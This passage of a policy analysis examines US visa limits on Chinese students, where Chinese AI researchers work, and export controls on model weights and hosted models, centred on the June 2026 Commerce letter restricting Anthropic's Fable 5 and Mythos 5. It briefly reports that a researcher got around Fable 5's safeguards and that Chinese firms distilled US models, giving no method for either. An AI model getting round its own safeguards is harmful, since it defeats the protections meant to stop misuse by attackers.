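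Visa revocations of all kinds have since accelerated. The total since January 2025 was more than 175,000 on August 10, 2026, according to Greene's *The Trump Administration Has Revoked More Than 175,000 Visas* (2026). By October 20 it had passed 300,000, according to CNA's *Trump administration says it has revoked over 300,000 visas* (2026). The department revoked about 125,000 visas in those ten weeks, after revoking 175,000 in almost nineteen months. Both totals include tourists and workers, so they don't show whether Chinese students were part of the increase.

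### Fewer visas, slightly fewer students

The government issued 28 per cent fewer student visas to Chinese nationals in 2025 than in 2024, according to Inside Higher Ed figures quoted in *International enrollment in American higher ed declined in 2025* (Alexander, 2026). Between May and August, when most students get their visas, the number fell from 61,075 to 40,034, according to a Center for Immigration Studies count reported by The College Fix.

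The plan's effect looks smaller when China is compared with other countries. The pause in visa interviews affected all of them at the start of the busiest season, and Caixin's *U.S. Student Visas for Chinese and Indian Nationals Plummet Under Trump* (2026) reports that the worldwide refusal rate reached its highest level in a decade. According to The PIE News, student visas fell over the summer by 35 per cent for China, 62 per cent for India, 72 per cent for Nepal, 25 per cent for Vietnam and 21 per cent for South Korea.

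Without Rubio's announcement, visas for Chinese students might have fallen as much as those for Vietnamese or South Korean students. On that assumption, the remaining decline is 10 to 14 percentage points, or roughly 6,000 to 8,500 visas. But if India is the better comparison, visas for Chinese students fell less than expected. The figures don't show which comparison is better, and they don't distinguish students whom the announcement deterred from those who preferred a Chinese university anyway.

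Enrolment figures are even less sensitive to the plan, because most of the students and graduates they cover had arrived before Rubio's announcement. The Institute of International Education's summary of its annual Open Doors survey, *U.S. Colleges and Universities Host 1.1M International Students* (2026), counts 254,458 Chinese students in 2025–26, 4 per cent fewer than the year before. Graduate and undergraduate numbers each fell by 5 per cent, to 114,043 and 74,594 respectively. The total also includes 61,545 people in Optional Practical Training, which lets foreign graduates work temporarily in their field.

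Chinese enrolment was already falling before the plan. The Associated Press gives 277,398 students for 2023–24, and the latest figures imply about 265,000 for 2024–25, which is also a decline of about 4 per cent. In the year that Chinese graduate enrolment fell by 5 per cent, Indian graduate enrolment fell by 34 per cent.

### Where Chinese AI researchers train and work

The fullest recent data on AI researchers are in the Carnegie Endowment's *Who’s Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* (Damien Ma and Binyi Yang, September 2026). Ma and Yang sampled more than 10,000 authors, 40 per cent of the total, from the 2025 NeurIPS conference, one of the most important in machine learning. They recorded where each author took a first degree, as a proxy for country of origin, and where each now works. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) gives figures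 for 2019 from the first study in the series, which covered 675 authors.

| Share of NeurIPS authors | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First degree in China | 29% | 46% | 57% |
| Working in the United States | 59% | 46% | 34% |
| Working in China | 11% | 27% | 41% |
| Among those with a first degree in China, working in China | 37% | 57% | 69% |

China-educated researchers who work abroad have barely changed as a share of the whole field. In 2019, 63 per cent of China-educated authors worked abroad, which was 18 per cent of all authors (0.29 × 0.63). The same calculation gives 20 per cent for 2022 and 18 per cent for 2025, so nearly all of China's growth has come from people who work in China. China-educated researchers also make up a larger share of US-based authors than they did in 2022, by 4 percentage points. The last row can suggest that the United States is losing its supply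 of Chinese researchers if it is read without the first row.

Ma and Yang think more Chinese researchers stay in China because AI industry jobs there are easier to find and US visa rules, including Proclamation 10043, are tighter. Their data cannot separate the two causes. The largest rise came between 2019 and 2022, when the pandemic also closed borders. Rubio's plan cannot have contributed, because authors submitted their papers for the 2025 conference about two weeks before he announced it.

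These counts also change slowly. A professor who left Beijing in 2005 still counts as a Chinese researcher in America, so a sharp drop in new arrivals would take years to show up. Such a drop may be under way. Fortune (2026) cites a Stanford report that found the number of AI scholars moving to the United States had fallen by 89 per cent since 2017, though this figure covers all nationalities.

In October 2026, a New York Times article, republished by The Straits Times as *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026), highlighted another Carnegie figure. In 2025, 30 AI researchers with Chinese first degrees worked in the United States for every one with an American first degree who worked in China, down from 46 to 1 in 2022. The ratio doesn't measure how many Chinese graduates return, because someone who graduates from Tsinghua, earns a doctorate at Stanford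 and then goes home is in neither group.

Sheehan and Zhuang's 2019 sample included 100 researchers with Chinese first degrees at US institutions. In 2025, 87 of them were still at US institutions, ten worked in China and three were elsewhere. The sample is small, and it leaves out anyone who had gone home before 2019, so it probably overstates how many arriving students stay. But Ambrose cites a similar result from a larger National Science Foundation study, which found that about 80 per cent of Chinese students with US doctorates in STEM subjects were still in the country ten years later.

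### Does exclusion cost the United States more than China?

Stay rates are the main reason to think that excluding Chinese students would hurt the United States more than China. If the United States refuses 100 Chinese doctoral students and 80 of them would have stayed, it loses 80 long-term researchers to prevent 20 from taking their training elsewhere. China would still have those 20, without whatever they would have learned in America, and might also keep many of the 80. The exclusion would be justified only if each returning graduate's American training were worth more to China than the careers of four researchers are worth to the United States.

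The calculation overstates the case for open admission in two ways. Universities can often give a refused student's place to someone else, so the United States loses only the difference in ability between the two. The stay rates are also for people with doctorates, but most people Proclamation 10043 blocks are probably master's students, who may be more likely to leave.

Even a small number of returning graduates can have a large effect. Of the ten in Sheehan and Zhuang's sample, two founded companies, two took leading roles at large technology firms and five became professors at top Chinese universities. One founder, Yang Zhilin, earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon and later started Moonshot AI. The Straits Times' *Why the US is losing Chinese AI stars* (2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 model ranked alongside the flagship models of OpenAI and Anthropic in July 2026. According to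 his supervisor, Yang turned down American opportunities because he would have regretted not trying to start a company.

DeepSeek is the better-documented case. In a study for the Hoover Institution, Emerson Johnston and Amy Zegart (2026) traced the careers of the 356 researchers who wrote the company's seven main papers. Eighty had worked or studied at a US institution. They were the most accomplished group, averaging 4,108 citations each, and most of them are now in China. Time spent in the US made no difference to whether they returned. The study can't show how often Chinese graduates go home, because it includes only people who worked on a Chinese company's papers, but it does show that US-trained researchers contributed to one of China's best laboratories.

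The same study suggests limits to what excluding Chinese students could achieve. Of the 271 authors whose careers Johnston and Zegart could trace, 145 had never held a position outside China, including ten of the 31 people who worked on all seven papers. A complete ban on Chinese students would have left DeepSeek with more than half of these researchers unaffected and the rest less experienced. It would also have deprived American laboratories of the work that the rest did there before leaving. The Quincy Institute stresses this benefit in its case for keeping exchanges open.

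For doctoral students in AI, the evidence therefore favours the view that the United States loses more than it gains from broad exclusion, but the evidence against narrow limits is much weaker. Maria Zuber, a professor at MIT, told Congress in 2025 that the benefits of admitting Chinese students outweigh the risks, but she also said that MIT does not accept postdoctoral researchers from the Seven Sons. A limit that narrow excludes few researchers, so even a small security gain could justify it, whereas Rubio's criteria, on their widest reading, would exclude tens of thousands.

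## When access to model weights or a hosted model counts as an export

Visa limits affect what Chinese researchers can learn inside American laboratories. The government can also limit who gets the models those laboratories build, and how export law applies depends on the form of access. Someone who has a model's weights can run it on any large enough computer, retrain it, remove its safeguards and copy it for others, and the developer can't take it back. Someone who uses a hosted model only sends prompts to the provider's computers and receives answers, and the provider can refuse a request or close the account.

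The Commerce Department has tried to control access to both model weights and hosted models. Its public rule of January 2025 covered weights but not hosted models. In June 2026, in a letter to one company, it treated the use of a hosted model as an export for the first time.

### Control 4E091 in the AI Diffusion Rule

Most of the AI Diffusion Rule, formally the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), concerns chips. It kept the presumption of denial for export licenses to China and let companies from 18 partners, such as Japan and Germany, buy almost freely. For 2025 to 2027, it limited most other countries to chips with a combined performance score of 790 million each, equal to about 50,000 Nvidia H200s. Companies that met security conditions could buy more.

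The rule also added entry 4E091 to the control list, covering the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning. BIS reasoned that a model's design and code are often public or easy to reconstruct, but that producing the weights takes thousands of chips and several months, after which a thief could copy them anywhere instantly.

BIS used training computation as a stand-in for capability and accepted that better measures might appear. It set the threshold at 10^26 operations because weaker models were already stored around the world and available from foreign developers. A cluster of 20,000 chips, each sustaining 4 × 10^14 operations a second, would reach that threshold in about 145 days. The 2,048 H800s on which DeepSeek trained its V3 model would need almost four years at the same rate per chip.

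BIS would by default refuse licences for China, India, Brazil and every other country outside the partner group. Companies from the partner countries could hold the weights without a licence if they met security conditions, except in China and other countries under a US arms embargo.

The control also covered closed weights that a developer produced abroad on controlled chips. A Chinese company that trained such a model on Nvidia chips in Malaysia would have needed a US licence to send the weights to China.

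The rule partly covered deemed exports, meaning releases to foreign persons inside the United States. It exempted "permanent regular employees" of companies headquartered in the United States or a partner country, so a Chinese engineer on Anthropic's permanent staff could have worked with the weights. It had no such exemption for students or visitors.

Open weights were exempt however much computation their training took, because export law does not control published information. BIS also judged that the benefits of open models outweighed their risks for the time being. A closed model also needed no licence if its training took less computation than it would take to match the best open model, so the effective threshold could rise above 10^26 as open models improved.

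The rule did not place new restrictions on hosted models. The Bureau of Industry and Security presented this as an advantage of controlling where the weights are, because people abroad could keep using even the most advanced American models.

### A rescission without a repeal

On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* quotes the department's argument that the rule "would have stifled American innovation" and burdened companies. The department also complained that the rule had demoted dozens of friendly countries to a second tier.

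BIS issued three guidance documents the same day, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025). One dealt with smuggling and another with Huawei's chips. The third, *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), warned that training AI models on advanced chips could help military intelligence or weapons programmes in China. A company might therefore need a licence to supply chips to a foreign cloud provider, or to help with the training itself, if it knew the model was for a Chinese party with such a purpose.

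The guidance had no computing threshold, so it could apply to much smaller models than 4E091 did. But it depended on knowledge of a military or weapons purpose, which a cloud provider will rarely have and has little commercial reason to seek. BIS's November 2026 rule on rented computing depends instead on where the data centre's customers are headquartered, which is much easier to find out.

The law firm Baker McKenzie wrote in *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance on Huawei ICs* that BIS planned to issue a formal rescission notice and a replacement rule, but had given no timetable. The provisions on weights were still in the regulations on August 7, 2026, unchanged since January 2025, according to *License Exception Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA)* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. An American company that sent controlled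 weights to Shanghai that summer would have broken the written rule and relied on BIS's promise not to enforce it.

### The letter of June 12, 2026

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of Mythos with extra safeguards. The company had held Mythos back from wide release after warning about its hacking abilities. Reddie (2026) recounts in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that a researcher at Amazon found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and that Amazon's chief executive told the government.

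The two sides disagree about how serious this was. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, wrote that the bypass made a cyber weapon workable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic answered that the bypass had exposed only a few minor software flaws, which other public models could also find. Rozenshtein (2026) describes both accounts in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* and considers the facts unclear.

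On the evening of June 12, Anthropic received an "is informed" letter, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, that required a licence before any foreign person anywhere in the world could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick wrote that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models, and he threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties", according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it shut both models down for everyone within hours.

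More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions. Two Republican and two Democratic members of the House wrote to Lutnick on June 18 to ask what evidence he had, whether unrestricted models had the same abilities, and whether the department had skipped a legally required consultation (Office of Representative Liccardo, 2026). Some observers suspected a political motive because the administration had blacklisted Anthropic earlier in the year, after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

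In a second letter on June 26, Lutnick allowed "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5. Anthropic described the partners as American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Fable 5 stayed offline. The department had lifted the order by July 1, when both models returned, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

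### Whether a prompt and its answer are an export

When a customer used Fable, its weights stayed on the servers. They did not leave the country, and no foreign person received them. To require a licence for ordinary users, the department therefore had to treat using the model as transferring it.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* makes the case against treating a prompt to a hosted model as a controlled release. A user never sees the weights, the architecture or the source code, and BIS wrote in 2016 that merely having potential access to a technology does not count as its release. The essay also points out that it is not a deemed export to give a foreign person in the United States a program's object code, the form that a computer runs, although a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. By the same reasoning, the possibility of copying a model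 through its answers should not make a prompt a controlled release.

In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS itself took the position that using software over the internet is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the opinions were still on the BIS website when the letter went out. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access, and Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that BIS lacked that power. The bill suggests this but doesn't prove it, since legislators also pass bills to settle doubts about existing powers.

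One of the government's two better arguments is distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. A company that collects enough answers from a hosted model can reproduce some of its abilities without obtaining the weights, so access on that scale can partly substitute for a transfer. This is a reason to control bulk querying, but it hardly applies to ordinary use, such as a Canadian lawyer asking for a contract summary.

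The other argument is that an answer can be controlled technology if it contains information needed to make or use an item that export law covers. Rozenshtein thinks this is arguably true of outputs that would help an adversary carry out a cyberattack. If so, a provider that sends such an answer to Shenzhen has exported controlled technology, just as if an employee had emailed it. But most answers contain no such information, and Lutnick's letter named the models rather than a category of answers. To justify a ban on every prompt, the department would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not stop the dangerous answers, which the two sides dispute.

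Mayer Brown identifies two legal grounds for the letter: a power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies and a regulation on military-intelligence users. The second ground was a further weakness in the letter's legal basis, because the regulation concerns a short list of countries that includes China and Russia, but the licence requirement applied equally to Canadian, Japanese and Chinese users.

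Export law exempts published software, and Anthropic might have had its own defence that Fable qualified because anyone could sign up for it. This looks weaker than the argument about release, since the public could use Fable but could not obtain a copy.

Under existing law, the objectors have the better case on hosted access, but the department would have a much stronger case for controlling weights. A court may never rule on the question. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23, but it has little left to win now that the order has been lifted.

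### Model access in December 2026

No public rule now requires an American company to get an export licence before a person in China uses its hosted model. The Commerce Department is not enforcing control 4E091. But it has not given up the power it claimed in June, and it doesn't have to publish "is informed" letters, so other developers may have received one without the public knowing.

Separately from export law, a June 2026 executive order set up a voluntary framework under which developers give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it creates no licensing requirement, but OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. Lawfare calls the result a licensing system in practice. In early November the administration was refusing to release information about how the framework operates, according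 to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

The rules give different answers in four test cases:

| Person | AI Diffusion Rule as written | June 12 letter | Public rules, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese doctoral student whose US laboratory gives them closed weights | licence needed above the threshold, unless a permanent employee | licence needed for the two named models | no enforced requirement |
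| The same student downloading open weights | no licence | not covered | no licence |
| User in Shenzhen sending prompts | no licence | licence needed for the two named models | no licence |
| Chinese-born permanent resident of the US | no licence | no licence | no licence |

The hardest case is a student who works with closed weights, for example when a developer lends them to a university for safety research. The exclusion for fundamental research would not apply, because the weights are a company's unpublished property. Under 4E091, the laboratory would have had to show that the student was a permanent regular employee, which is doubtful for someone on a doctoral stipend, or apply for a licence that BIS would have refused by default. Today the developer's contract probably restricts the student's access more than export controls do.

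If the student downloads open weights, nobody needs a licence, even if the open model is as capable as the closed one. If the student then fine-tuned the model, the new version would have stayed exempt under 4E091 unless the extra training took more than 2.5 × 10^25 operations, or about 36 days on the 20,000-chip cluster. That limit could have risen, and few university laboratories have anywhere near enough computing power to reach it.

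The barrier for the user in Shenzhen is commercial, because OpenAI and Anthropic had both excluded mainland China from their services before the June letter. A user there typically needs a false location, someone else's account or an intermediary to get access.

A US permanent resident is not a foreign person, wherever they were born, and could lawfully have used Fable throughout June if Anthropic had been able to tell users apart. Sending closed weights to a relative in Shanghai would still be an export, as it would be for any American. The deemed-export rule is based on a person's most recent citizenship, so the Diffusion Rule would have treated a Chinese-born citizen of Canada as Canadian, but the June letter covered them like any other foreign person.

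### Would limiting access work?

A control on weights does not prevent harm done through a hosted model, because someone who wants working attack code needs only the model's output. If a model's safeguards fail, restricting who can use it is one of the few remedies left, and the government can impose that restriction faster than a developer can retrain the model.

Distillation is the other main reason. On September 8, 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). How much distillation has helped them is uncertain. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) quotes an unnamed US official as saying that Washington saw it as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed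 the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Chinese officials reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique. It is not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use outputs to build competing models.

The Diffusion Rule partly addressed distillation. If more than a tenth of a model's training used unpublished data from a single closed model, the developer had to add the computation used to train that closed model to its own total. A small distilled model could therefore exceed the threshold of 10^26 operations. But a Chinese company could avoid the control by publishing the weights. If its open model was good enough, publication would also free American closed models of similar ability from the control.

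A nationality test would do little more to stop companies that already evade a ban. Anyone who distils Claude from China has got past Anthropic's ban on Chinese users, and would presumably give a false nationality too. The threat of penalties would make providers check more carefully. But the strongest evidence of distillation is the pattern of use, such as thousands of coordinated accounts asking systematic questions, and a provider can look for that without knowing anyone's citizenship.

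Citizenship is also hard to check. An email address and a payment card don't establish it, and staff of a dozen nationalities may share one business account. Anthropic had only hours to comply in June. With several months' notice, a provider could demand identity documents, but customers would give up some privacy and some would leave. The June 26 letter more practically approved organisations by name and gave their foreign employees access too. That works for a few hundred companies running a dangerous model, but not for a consumer product.

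The remaining objection is that foreign customers will look for suppliers outside the US. There are no good figures on whether the June shutdown drove any away, and 19 days is a short time to change supplier. Rozenshtein thought a long ban could shake confidence in the whole American AI industry. A Canadian firm that lost Fable overnight has an obvious reason to keep a second model ready, and an open Chinese model is attractive because the US government can't switch it off.

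The best open models are some months behind the leading American ones, so customers who need the strongest system have less reason to switch to them. For other customers, the objection that export controls push buyers toward Chinese alternatives is more serious for models than for chips. Huawei can't make enough chips to supply the buyers Nvidia has to turn away, but any number of customers can download the same Chinese model.
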